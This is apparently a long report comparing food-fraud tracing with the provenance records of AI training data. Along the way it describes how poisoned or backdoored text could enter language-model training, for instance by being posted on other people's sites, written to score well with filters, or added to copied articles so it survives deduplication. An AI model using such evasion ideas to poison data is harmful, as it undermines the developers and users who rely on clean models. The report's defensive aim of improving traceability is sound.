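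Dutch prosecutors had similar trouble with Van Hattem Vlees, a meat company whose records were too incomplete to show where slaughtered meat had come from or where it had gone. Food Safety Magazine reports that the prosecutors also criticised two firms for doing what their client asked without checking whether it was correct. For the fraud to work, these firms only had to copy what the client told them into their own records.

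### What the auditors were looking for

The companies that bought the horsemeat had checked their suppliers in the way that was normal in the trade. Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, led the British government's review after the scandal and told members of parliament why those checks had failed (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014). He said that companies audited their direct suppliers, but the auditors looked at hygiene and safety, and nobody really looked for fraud. Firms exchanged contracts with very nice specifications, he said, but did little to verify that anyone met them.

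An auditor working this way could visit a factory, find clean equipment and a delivery note for every pallet, and truthfully report no problems. In the French case, the horsemeat was already labelled as beef when it reached the factory. To detect the fraud, the auditor would have needed to visit Spanghero and compare its purchases with its sales rather than inspect its premises.

Elliott thought the risk was greatest among traders, who buy and sell meat without handling it, and in places that store it for a long time. Processing increases the risk, because one large frozen block of meat looks much like another. According to The Grocer's report on Elliott's interim findings, regulators didn't class traders and brokers as food businesses, so they escaped the scrutiny that processors faced. The Grocer also reported that inspectors considered cold stores a low risk, since nobody processes food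 there, so they visited them less often and announced many of the visits in advance.

Even an unannounced visit might have found nothing, because a cold store is kept at around minus 18°C and much of the stock is out of reach without a forklift truck. Elliott believed that a fraudster could thaw meat, repack it, relabel it and freeze it again at the weekend with little fear of discovery. Inspectors had ranked sites by hygiene risk, which justified leaving cold stores until last but was the wrong measure for finding fraud.

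The same review described a cold store in Northern Ireland that inspectors raided in 2005 after a shipping company reported a suspicious container. They found packing and labelling equipment and a large supply of forged veterinary health marks, the official stamps that certify meat as fit to eat. The marks appeared to come from plants all over the EU. The business was repacking animal by-products as meat for people, and a buyer who checked for the official stamp would have found one. Elliott estimated the criminal profit on the stock in the building that day at £2.5 million to £3 million.

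Meat prices had also been a warning sign, which anyone could have noticed without access to suppliers' files. Elliott told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that the price of prime red meat had risen by more than 30% over five years, while the price of low-quality meat had not changed. After the scandal, the price of low-quality meat rose by about 50%. Neil Parish, a member of the committee, added that supermarkets had been buying the cheap burgers for less than it would have cost to make them from beef.

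A company that buys training data could easily repeat the auditors' mistake. It might check a supplier's computer security and licences, because those are familiar risks, and learn nothing about whether anyone had tampered with the text.

### Lead in cinnamon applesauce

In the applesauce case, the false record was about what the cinnamon contained; there is no sign that anyone lied about who had supplied whom. The Examination, a news organisation working with The New York Times and El Universo, traced the cinnamon from Sri Lanka to Ecuador, where a mill ground the sticks into powder. The distributor Negasmart sold the powder to Austrofood, a manufacturer that mixed it into apple puree for small children. Austrofood's pouches were sold in the United States under the brands WanaBana, Schnucks and Weis.

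FDA inspectors found 5,110 and 2,270 parts per million of lead in two samples of cinnamon from Austrofood's factory, according to the agency's *Investigation of Elevated Lead & Chromium Levels* (2023). The international body that sets food standards was considering a limit of 2.5 parts per million. Further analysis identified lead chromate, a coloured compound that people have illegally added to spices to make them heavier and brighter. The FDA's leading hypothesis, which it repeats in its *Post-Incident Response Activities*, is that somebody added it for profit.

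Austrofood twice considered the risk of lead in its ingredients and concluded that it needed no special control, according to the FDA's warning letter to the company, *AUSTROFOOD S.A.S. MARCS-CMS 679052* (2024). Its hazard analysis from November 2022 mentioned lead in ingredients generally. A second analysis, from September 2023, considered lead in cinnamon specifically and ruled out special controls on the grounds that the supplier had no history of problems. Both relied on buying from an approved supplier and receiving certificates of analysis.

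The certificate for this cinnamon described it as virtually free of lead. Austrofood didn't test the cinnamon or the applesauce before shipping, according to The Examination. Negasmart would not discuss the certificate, but said it had complied with every regulation and quality standard. Austrofood's rules required a visit to each Ecuadorian supplier at least once a year. It replaced the visit to Negasmart with what it called a desk audit, a review of documents, so it was checking the certificate only against other documents.

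The American importers were supposed to be another safeguard, but they also relied on audits. One private auditor gave Austrofood an A+ for safety while its pouches were poisoning children. The FDA's *Purcell International MARCS-CMS 680631* (2024) describes the audits that the importer of the Schnucks and Weis pouches relied on. One auditor listed heavy metals among the hazards but didn't examine how Austrofood controlled them. Another, in October 2023, looked at the technical sheet for the ground cinnamon but didn't consider what might be wrong with the cinnamon. A different importer had no written hazard analysis for the puree when inspectors asked for one, according to the FDA's *Caribbean Produce Exchange LLC* (2024).

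Purcell had one laboratory result. In June 2023 a laboratory working for Austrofood tested one lot of the cinnamon applesauce and found less than 0.08 parts per million of lead. After the product reached the United States, another test found 1.44 parts per million, at least eighteen times as much. The FDA gives no reason for the difference. The lead may have been unevenly spread between lots, or the first test may have been faulty. Either way, a clean result from one lot was weak evidence about the other 38 lots that the company eventually recalled.

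Two parents in North Carolina exposed the problem. In the summer of 2023, routine screening found lead in the blood of both their young children, and within weeks the levels had doubled. Health officials searched the family's home and the children's day care and found no source. The parents' blood was normal, so they began to suspect the pouches, the one food only the children ate. State tests found very high levels of lead in the pouches. By then Austrofood's contaminated products had been on the market for most of a year.

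The company recalled 39 lots, nearly three million pouches, on 29 October 2023. By 22 March 2024 the CDC had received reports of 519 cases, of which 136 were confirmed, 345 probable and 38 suspected. Lead poisoning often has no obvious symptoms in children, so without routine blood tests the pouches could have stayed on sale longer.

As in the horsemeat case, the records became useful once someone had a reason to check them. Four days after the recall began, the FDA learned from the company's records that the Schnucks and Weis pouches were affected as well as WanaBana's. The company's customer lists also showed deliveries to Cuba and the United Arab Emirates.

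The FDA could trace the cinnamon back too, although it had few records from Ecuador. Greenlee and Cataldo (2024), in *Lead and Chromium/Fruit Puree Pouches/Nov 2023*, an internal FDA summary, explain how investigators narrowed the search. Negasmart had several suppliers of ground cinnamon, but only two had provided any during the months in question. One was a miller, Carlos Aguilera, and the other had sent its cinnamon sticks to him for grinding, so all the cinnamon had passed through the same mill. Ecuadorian officials reported that the unground sticks contained no lead, which also pointed to the grinding stage.

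No one has proven that Aguilera added the lead chromate. Ecuador's food safety agency called him the likely source and said he had operated without a permit. But investigators found contaminated cinnamon only in packages collected from his customers, not at the mill, and Aguilera told reporters he hadn't added lead chromate. Tracing showed where the routes met, but it could not show who had added the lead there or rule out that it was added somewhere nearby.

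The FDA had little power to find out more. Negasmart and Aguilera did not ship anything to the United States, so American inspectors could not take direct action against them. Ecuador's regulators could, but they had never tested cinnamon for toxins, and nearly half of their laboratory equipment was out of service when the FDA asked for help, according to The Examination. In June 2024 the FDA placed Negasmart on its import alerts, which allow officials to stop a firm's goods at the border, although Ecuador said the company did not export any goods.

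The recall also showed that food can stay on shelves after a trace forward has succeeded. WanaBana's distributor notified the retailer Dollar Tree in writing on the day the recall began. According to the FDA's *Dollar Tree Inc. MARCS-CMS 674301* (2024), inspectors were still finding pouches on the chain's shelves on 19 December, more than seven weeks later. Staff at some shops told them that headquarters had never mentioned a recall. Dollar Tree had blocked the product at its tills, but a parent in Washington state let a child eat a pouch while shopping and discovered the block only when trying to pay.

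### Melamine in Chinese milk

A lead test would have found the lead in the cinnamon, but the adulterated milk that Chinese dairies bought in 2008 passed the test they ran.

Many small farmers sold their milk to collecting stations, which pooled it and sold it on to large dairies such as Sanlu. Adding water increases the volume of milk and so the seller's income, but it also dilutes the protein, and the dairies measured protein to detect exactly this. They did so indirectly. Protein contains nitrogen, which is easy to measure, so a laboratory would measure all the nitrogen in a sample and multiply by a standard factor:

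$\text{protein} = 6.38 \times \text{nitrogen}$

The formula works as long as nearly all the nitrogen in the milk comes from protein. Melamine, a white powder used to make plastics, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight. One gram of it therefore registers as roughly 4.25 grams of protein, although it contains none.

Suppose a litre of good milk contains 30 grams of protein. If a seller replaces a fifth of the milk with water, the protein falls to 24 grams, and the dairy would notice the shortfall. But adding only 1.4 grams of melamine brings the reading back to 30. The dairy's laboratory then records a normal result, which is accurate only in that the instrument did give that reading.

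This fraud took some knowledge of how the dairies tested their milk, but individual sellers didn't need it. A Chinese court convicted one man of manufacturing hundreds of tonnes of a melamine mixture for sale as "protein powder". The trick wasn't new, as melamine had turned up in American pet food the year before, and The Examination reports that hundreds of dogs died. Laboratories could have tested for melamine directly, but dairies continued to test for nitrogen.

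The fraud came to light because babies who drank the milk fell ill. Doctors in several provinces began to see kidney stones, which are normally very rare in babies. Sanlu had been receiving complaints since late 2007 and had found melamine in its formula by early August 2008. It did not announce a recall until 11 September, after the government of New Zealand, where its part-owner Fonterra is based, had raised the matter with Beijing. About 300,000 children fell ill and six died.

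Delivery records could help the authorities identify which stations had sold to which dairies, but they were less useful for containing the damage. Inspectors tested infant formula from 109 Chinese companies and found melamine in the products of 22, so withdrawing milk from one supplier, or even one company, would not have solved the problem. The stations had also mixed good milk with bad when they pooled it.

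People who filter training data can probably learn more from this fraud than from the other three. Their filters also measure something that usually accompanies good text, such as fluent grammar or the absence of banned words, so an attacker who knows what a filter measures can write poisoned text that scores well.

### Ordinary grain with organic certificates

No laboratory test can reliably tell whether grain is organic. A test may find traces of pesticide or genetic engineering that show it isn't, but maize grown with synthetic fertiliser is otherwise much the same as maize grown without it. Buyers are paying for how a farmer grew the crop, so they have to depend on records of where it came from. Organic grain is similar in this way to data whose value lies in its provenance.

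American organic farms need a certificate from an accredited body, which reviews the farm's plans and inspects it once a year. Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Missouri, had genuine certificates for fields in Missouri and Nebraska. According to federal prosecutors, he sold more than $142 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, and the great majority of it was not organic. Some came from uncertified fields, and some came from certified fields that growers had treated with banned chemicals. He sometimes mixed in a little organic grain.

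The certificates were authentic, and the certifier would have confirmed this to any buyer who telephoned. But they applied to land, not to any particular load of grain. Nobody tracked how many bushels Constant sold under each certificate, so he could present the same one with any number of deliveries.

A mass balance is a check that a supplier hasn't sold more than it could have bought or produced. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 certified acres that yield 120 bushels of maize each, and sells 100,000 bushels to each of five buyers. Each buyer can check that 1,000 acres would produce the amount it bought. But only someone who sees all five sales will notice that the farmer has sold 500,000 bushels from land that could have grown 120,000.

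One-step records don't combine those sales into a total. The seller has all the figures and the certifier can ask for them, but someone still has to add them up. In Constant's case, that took a federal criminal investigation. Elliott had described the same discrepancy on a larger scale when he told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that the world sells far more organic food than it produces.

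Constant pleaded guilty to fraud in 2018, and a court in Iowa sentenced him to just over ten years in prison the following year. Three Nebraska farmers who had grown grain for the scheme also went to prison. His sales records helped prosecutors value the fraud and helped the court decide how much he should forfeit, but by then farmers had fed most of the grain to animals and sold the meat as organic.

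Adding up sales works against a fraudster like Constant because he had to sell a lot to make money, but a data poisoner may need to deliver very little data.

### Six ways the records failed

Some of these frauds involved more than one kind of failure. The table lists the failures separately because each calls for a different check, and a company that adopts one check may still be exposed to the other failures.

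| Failure | Example | Why the next buyer noticed nothing | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry at the start | Constant sold grain from uncertified fields as organic | Later records repeated the first description | Inspecting the fields during the growing season |
| Identity changed midway | Spanghero bought horse and sold it as beef | Comigel saw Spanghero's sale but not its purchase | Comparing Spanghero's purchases with its sales, or a DNA test |
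| Certificate in place of a test | Austrofood accepted a document describing the cinnamon as virtually free of lead | A wrong certificate looks like a correct one | Testing each lot of cinnamon for lead |
| A test the adulterant passes | Milk sellers used melamine to raise the nitrogen reading | The protein result was normal | Testing for melamine itself |
| Volumes nobody added up | Constant sold more organic grain than his certified land could grow | Each buyer knew only how much it had bought | Comparing total sales with certified acreage |
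| A supplier beyond the inspector's reach | The FDA could not act directly against the Ecuadorian mill or distributor | Importers audited the manufacturer and not the firms behind it | Visits to the mill by Austrofood or by Ecuadorian inspectors |

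## What records of origin does training data carry today?

All four food frauds took place in industries that kept records, even if some entries were false. Much training data has no public record at all. For a few open research models, anyone can trace a training step back to the web pages it used, but the companies that make the leading models rarely say which datasets they used.

### What the crawl records

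Most pretraining text starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own, but many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how the company Hugging Face turned 96 of those snapshots into FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Each document in it carries a record. The *FineWeb Datasheet* prints one for a short passage about a peanut dessert:

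| Field | Entry | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | e5a3e79a-13d4-4147-a26e-167536fcac5d | The page's entry at Common Crawl |
| Crawl | CC-MAIN-2021-43 | The snapshot |
| Address | A recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée on the UK Allrecipes site | The page the text came from |
| Date | 15 October 2021, 21:20:12 UTC | When the crawler copied the page |
| Archive file | A file name ending in 00600.warc.gz | Where Common Crawl stores its copy |
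| Language | English, score 0.948729 | A language classifier's verdict and confidence |
| Length | 69 tokens | The size of the extracted text |

This record is more precise than most of the food records in the inspector general's test. An investigator can open the archive file and see the page as it was that evening, even if the site has since changed or deleted it.

But these records have no field for the author. In the attack Graf and colleagues studied, the poisoner posts on other people's websites, so the recorded address would lead to a site whose owner had nothing to do with the poison. Only the owner's logs could show who posted it.

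Other open collections keep different details for different sources. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens in which web documents are stored with their addresses, Reddit posts with their forum and thread number, and code with the name of the repository it came from. A thread number narrows the search to one conversation, though several people may have taken part in it. A repository's name doesn't show who added a particular line or when.

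These details can be kept or lost when somebody else repackages the data. In *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a row from a July 2025 crawl still has the page's address, archive record number, date and source file. In the rows from a 2013 crawl in Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, an educational subset of FineWeb, the date field is empty, so an investigator would have to look for the date in the archive file or its name.

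### Extraction and filtering

A saved page is mostly code, menus and advertising, so the next step is to extract the main text. What counts as main text depends on the program and its settings. For example, *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, used an extractor set to leave out comments. That setting would also remove any poison an attacker had put there.

FineWeb's records don't show what the extractor removed from each page. The datasheet lists the processing steps for the dataset as a whole, including one that replaces email addresses and public IP addresses. Because Hugging Face published the code, someone with enough computing power could rerun the steps and compare the results with the original pages. A buyer who received only the finished text couldn't do this.

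*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for how crawled pages are filtered. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's staff started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and kept about 39 billion after removing pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, spam, and anything not in English.

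### Which copy survives

Removing duplicates probably destroys more information about origin than any other step. The web is full of copies, and models learn more efficiently without most of them. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, and then near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. This left 9.8 billion documents.

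They kept the copy with the most recent crawl date from each group of near-copies, while Hugging Face's team kept one at random. Either choice is reasonable for training a model, but the earliest copy is usually the most useful for tracing. Suppose an attacker publishes a passage on one site and 40 other sites copy it. Hugging Face's method could keep the copy from any of the 41 sites, and the other method would keep the copy from whichever site the crawler visited last.

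The surviving copy may also differ from the discarded ones. Penedo and colleagues set their matching program to look for documents that are at least 75% similar. It detects about 77% of pairs that are exactly 75% similar and nearly all pairs that are 85% similar. An attacker could therefore copy an honest article and add a poisoned paragraph, and the program might keep the attacker's version and discard the original.

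Hugging Face preserved some history in FineWeb, but it did so to improve model performance. Its team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the test models. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. A page that Common Crawl saved in several years can therefore appear several times in FineWeb, each time with its own date.

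Developers can delete duplicate texts and still keep a record of where each copy appeared. The RefinedGAW team extracted text from 785.8 million saved pages and gave each text an identifier computed from its cryptographic hash, so exact copies shared an identifier. Removing the duplicates left 111 million texts. For each one, the team kept a summary of the addresses, crawls and times at which it had appeared, along with links to different versions from the same address. An investigator could use this to look for the earliest known copy. The method matches only exact copies, so a text with one character changed would have a separate history.

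As its last step, the Olmo 3 team removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, leaving at least one copy of each somewhere in the collection. This removed 14% of the text. A document that lost a passage this way no longer matches the page at its address, even if the page hasn't changed.

In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on the published Olmo 3 data. They found that stretches of text in the web portion were marked for removal, with no explanation of how to apply the marks, so they left the text in. The marks affected 14.3% of the documents but only 1.63% of the text. The team therefore trained on slightly different data from Olmo 3's makers, even though the dataset is one of the most openly documented available.

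### From the pool to the training run

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They choose how much text to take from each source and how often to repeat it. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and repeated the higher-quality pages more often. In one example from their paper, the best 5% of pages on a topic appear seven times and the worst 40% are left out. A list of the documents in a collection therefore doesn't show how often each one was used in training. In that example, a poisoned page rated among the best 5% could be used seven times but have only one record.

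The training program then cuts the documents into sequences and shuffles them. Without a record of the order, nobody can tell whether a model had seen a given page by a given point in training. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced the first models in the series, came with tools for reproducing the order and inspecting the data used at each step. The data mixes released with Olmo 3 are later reconstructions, although Ettinger and colleagues say they include every token the models trained on.

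Oba and colleagues have taken this furthest. They trained small research models of up to 3 billion parameters, with about 8.4 million tokens in each step. Their published records include a ledger of input files with checksums, which serve the same purpose as hashes, and an index of where every document begins. A command-line tool uses these records to list the sources, files, file versions and row numbers for any training step. As a test, they traced 170 sequences from eight points in training, and the documents they found reproduced exactly the tokens the models had read. Together with the original web records, these records make it possible to trace the data in a training step back to saved web pages.

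*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) checked whether a training run had followed the data order computed for it in advance. The study inserted 12,414 copies of documents into the training data of an OLMo 2 model, then compared the index saved by the training program with the intended order. The two matched, and every inserted copy was in its planned position. More detailed logs from the individual processors also matched, but these were kept for only part of the run.

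### Bought, commissioned and generated text

Little is public about the data that developers buy or commission. A developer presumably knows which firm it paid, but an invoice doesn't show where that firm got the text. The people who write and rate examples for fine-tuning are even harder to identify. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the history of fine-tuning datasets and listed their creators by institution. If one of a hundred annotators had planted bad examples, a record like this would identify only the university or company, which would then have to use its own files to work out who wrote them.

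Mahari and colleagues also found that the original sources are often lost after a few rounds of repackaging, in which compilers combine existing datasets into larger ones and cite the papers that introduced them. Volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to recover the sources, and even then, 7% of the datasets came from web text that the papers didn't identify.

Text written by other models is also hard to trace. After pretraining, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. Ettinger and colleagues label 20 of the 24 sources for this stage as synthetic, and those 20 supplied about 58% of the tokens. Some consist of reasoning produced by Google's Gemini and other companies' models. A record can name the model that wrote a passage, but if that model's own training data is secret, the passage can't be traced any further. *Tracing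 the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a second layer of unknown sources. This gap matters because generated text can pass on a model's habits invisibly, as Clarke and colleagues' number lists did.

Closed developers publish almost no records of where their training data came from. Hohensinner and colleagues, who surveyed 95 publications, say that the major companies keep both the origins of their data and their training processes secret for commercial reasons. Penedo and colleagues say the same is true of many models whose parameters are free to download, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies keep good internal records.

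### How accurate are the labels?

Researchers have audited licences more closely than most other parts of a dataset's record. A licence sets out what a user may do with the data, and getting it wrong can be expensive. The audits show how well a basic fact about a dataset is preserved as the dataset moves between websites, although licences have nothing to do with poisoning.

Mahari and colleagues examined 44 popular collections, which contained 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. For each dataset, they gathered the licences reported by its creators and by hosting sites, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. They sorted the results by whether they allowed commercial use, non-commercial use or academic use only, and compared their findings with the labels on three sites.

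| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the researchers found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| More permissive than the researchers found | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The researchers could find no licence for 31% of the datasets themselves, so more than half of the gaps on the sites were omissions that somebody could have fixed. The last row overstates mislabelling because it includes restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence. Many of the real errors came from contributors who had applied the licence for a project's code to its data. Constant's organic certificates, which applied to land rather than grain, failed similarly.

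A more recent audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), followed licence labels from datasets to models to applications. It covered common permissive licences, which let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets with such a label, 96.5% did not include the licence text. Where a dataset had complete paperwork, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the dataset's notice. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model they used. A copyright notice names the supplier one step up the chain, so these figures roughly measure how often that name is passed on.

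The same audit found a more basic problem with the names of training datasets, which were often incomplete. Of the 12,514 different names listed for the models in its sample, the researchers could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face, leaving nearly one in five unmatched.

A second study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains through 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Where the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases, so a developer who looked only at the model would not see that the dataset's licence was missing.

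Books3, for example, is a set of 196,640 books that came from a pirate library but circulated under a permissive software licence. Several companies trained models on it, including Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The licence label was wrong from the start, so even a user who copied it accurately would repeat the error.

Both studies could include only models whose publishers list their training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues put the share of such models on Hugging Face at 7.1%. In the 2009 food test, inspectors could ask each shop for its supplier's name and usually got an answer, but the pages for about 93% of these models list no training datasets. The audits also concentrated on popular models, and less popular ones may be better or worse.

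A dataset with no licence could still have other accurate records of its origin, such as a web address for every document. An investigator looking for poisoned data would need to know whether the addresses, dates and source files in training datasets are correct, but no audit of comparable size has tested this.

### Forms that few people fill in

Developers already have several standard ways to document data. A datasheet records how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is for. A model card gives similar information about a model, and on Hugging Face it has a field for listing training datasets. Software firms use a bill of materials to list the components of a program. Two widely used formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions that cover AI models. In 2024, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards for describing a dataset's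 source, history and permitted uses.

All of these mainly describe whole datasets. If publishers filled them in, the forms could help a developer trace FineWeb forward to the models that had used it, but not identify which of its documents was poisoned.

Developers mostly don't document where their training data came from. The 7.1% figure comes from a field that already exists on every model card and takes a minute to complete. Mahari and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers were writing fewer datasheets. They suggested that this was because modern collections combine so many sources that documenting them properly takes a lot of work, and because publishing a list of sources can invite copyright claims. Their solution was a program that assembles the documentation automatically from structured records, so that developers who combine two datasets can also combine their records.

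A comparison with ordinary software suggests that habits and tools matter more than the design of the form. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 74.2% of applications on GitHub had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models. Software developers have for years had programs that check licences, but according to the later study by Jewitt and colleagues, no existing tool checks them along a whole AI supply chain.

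### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including an open model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's template for the summary asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and to describe their other sources more generally. For text they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content taken. Smaller firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

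A domain is a whole website. If an attacker had posted in a thread on a large forum, the summary might show that the forum was in the training data, but not whether the developer had copied that thread, or when. A small site set up to spread poison would probably fall outside the top 10%. Developers must also keep more detailed documentation for regulators and firms that build on their models. This must cover the type and provenance of the data, but the Act does not require a record of each document.

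California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released to the public in the state since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. It must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), the period over which the data was collected, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether the system used synthetic data. The summary is too general for tracing, except that the collection dates could occasionally help an investigator rule something out. For example, if spammers took over a forum in March and collection had ended in January, the forum's later posts can't be the cause.

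An outsider can't easily check whether either kind of summary is complete. Lawmakers wrote both requirements largely with copyright, privacy and public accountability in mind, and a list of major sources may be enough for those purposes.

Official security guidance comes much closer to food tracing. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on protecting AI data. They treat poisoned data as one of the main risks and advise organisations to track where data came from and how it has changed, to keep that history in a signed log that allows additions but not alterations, and to check files against cryptographic hashes. The advice is voluntary, and organisations can decide how small a unit of data to track.

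| Record | Smallest unit it identifies | Help in tracing a poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| SwaFlow's ledger | One row in a source file | Leads from a training step to the document |
| FineWeb's records | One saved web page | Lead to the page, but not to the author |
| Dataset field on a model card | A dataset | Shows which models used the dataset, if publishers fill it in |
| EU public summary | A website domain | May confirm that a large site was among the sources |
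| California's summary | A dataset | May rule a source out by date |
| The May 2025 security advice | Whatever the organisation chooses | Could lead to the document if the organisation tracks documents |

### Data that comes with somebody else's model

Many firms never handle pretraining data. They download a finished model and fine-tune it or build it into a product. The pretraining data has already shaped the model's parameters, but the firm cannot inspect that data unless the model's maker has published it.

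When a model's publisher lists its training datasets, people can trace an application back to the data or a dataset forward to the applications that use it. Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, whose publisher names 21 training datasets. A developer of one of those applications could look up each dataset. The researchers also traced ImageNet-1K, a well-known set of pictures, to 243 models and from those to 1,709 applications. If somebody discovered poison in ImageNet-1K, they could use these links to find developers to warn, but they would miss every model whose publisher had left the dataset field blank.

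A firm that builds on Llama 3 has no list of the sources of the model's pretraining data. It could keep a perfect record of its own fine-tuning examples and still know nothing about any poison in the pretraining text. Under a rule that required each firm to record only its immediate supplier, the firm would record Meta, and any further tracing would depend on what Meta had recorded and was willing to disclose.

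## What would a lot of training data be, and what should its record contain?

A developer who wanted better records than these would first have to decide what counts as one lot. Food law mostly leaves that choice to firms. The European Union's *Directive 2011/91/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) defines a lot as a batch made or packaged "under practically the same conditions", and lets the producer, packager or first seller set the limits of each lot. The FDA's *Traceability Lot Code* guidance doesn't prescribe a size either, though it notes that smaller lots might reduce the amount of food affected by a recall. Some American firms track food to the minute of production, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

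Production conditions are a poor guide for grouping training data into lots. They work in a food factory because a dirty machine tends to spoil everything made on it that morning. But a crawler may save two web pages within the same second, and the same program may clean them both, even though the people who wrote them may have nothing to do with each other. The preamble to the EU directive advises against applying the idea of a lot to bulk goods, or to goods too varied to form a uniform batch, and most training data fits both descriptions.

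### Grouping data by who controlled it

A data lot is a set of documents or training examples grouped by who could have tampered with them. Anyone who could have tampered with one item in the lot could have tampered with the rest, but with few items outside it. Withdrawing the lot then removes most of what an attacker could have poisoned, without discarding data the attacker couldn't have reached.

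In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) looked for poisoned data by sorting the training set into groups that shared a feature of their origin, such as the sensor or user account that supplied them. They assumed that an attacker would control some sources but not all. They trained a model with and without each group, and discarded the group if the model did better without it.

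Their method also shows why evaluation data needs labels of origin. In a small simulation, they mixed 200 honest data points with 30 poisoned ones and used half for training and half for evaluation. Removing the poison from the training half alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison left in the evaluation half favoured the poisoned model. When they removed the suspect source from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%. The method was designed to counter attackers who want to make a model less accurate in general. It would probably miss a backdoor, which doesn't affect ordinary accuracy, but the grouping would still be useful with a better test.

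Five kinds of lot seem plausible for language models, and they do unequally well.

**A crawl archive file.** Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in 100,000 files, or about 21,400 pages per file. The pages came from 33.1 million registered domains, so an average file must contain pages from at least 331 of them. The owner of one domain couldn't have altered the others' pages, so a file is a poor choice of lot for tracing poison planted on the web. It is better suited to cases where someone breaks into the archive and replaces a file.

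A lot could be one domain's pages from one month, which would average about 65 pages in the August crawl. This works well for a shop or a personal blog, where the owner controls everything. The month matters because domains change hands. If a spammer buys a lapsed domain in June, the pages from May are probably still fine. But this lot is too broad for a forum, where thousands of people write, and too narrow to cover an attacker who posts comments on hundreds of unrelated sites.

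A vendor could have altered anything in a delivery, but it could also have altered its other deliveries. If the culprit was one of the vendor's suppliers, a delivery is too large a unit because it may include data from other sources. It makes more sense to treat a delivery as a container and list the smaller lots inside it separately.

A lot could be one annotator's session. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) suggests digitally signing each pair of example and label so that later alterations are obvious, but acknowledges that an attacker could still get hired as a labeller and supply bad labels from the start. A session is about the right size for a lot if somebody borrowed an annotator's account for an afternoon. If the annotator is dishonest, all of their sessions are suspect.

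A lot could be **one run of a text-generating model**. Anyone who tampered with the model or its standing instructions could have affected the whole run, and probably every other run of the same model. But if each prompt contained a different web page, a page's author might have influenced only the text generated from that page.

So the right grouping depends on who the attacker was, which nobody knows in advance. But a database can group the same documents by site, month, account, vendor or generating model, as long as each record includes those facts. The lot can then be the smallest group that one party controlled, and an investigator can widen the search if the evidence points to a vendor or a model.

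### What to record at each step

The list of tracking events in the FDA's *Food Traceability Rule* applies fairly directly to data, with some changes. The cooling event can be dropped. Mixing should have its own entry, although food law treats it as a kind of transformation. Training has no real counterpart in the list, because the food records stop before a shop sells to a customer.

| Data event | Nearest food event | What the firm should record |
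|---|---|---|
| Collect | Harvesting and first packing | New lot code; collector; site, account, annotator or model the data came from; dates; number of documents; hash of each document and of the lot |
| Receive | Receiving | Unchanged lot code; supplier; date; number of documents; whether the hashes matched |
| Transform | Transformation | New lot code; program, version and settings; which original each new document came from; which documents the program removed, including duplicates |
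| Mix | Transformation | Code for the mixture; codes of the lots used; number of documents taken from each; original lot code of every document |
| Ship | Shipping | Lot codes and who assigned them; recipient; date; number of documents |
| Train | None | Lots and their hashes; how often each was used and in what order; software, settings and random seeds; hash of the finished model |

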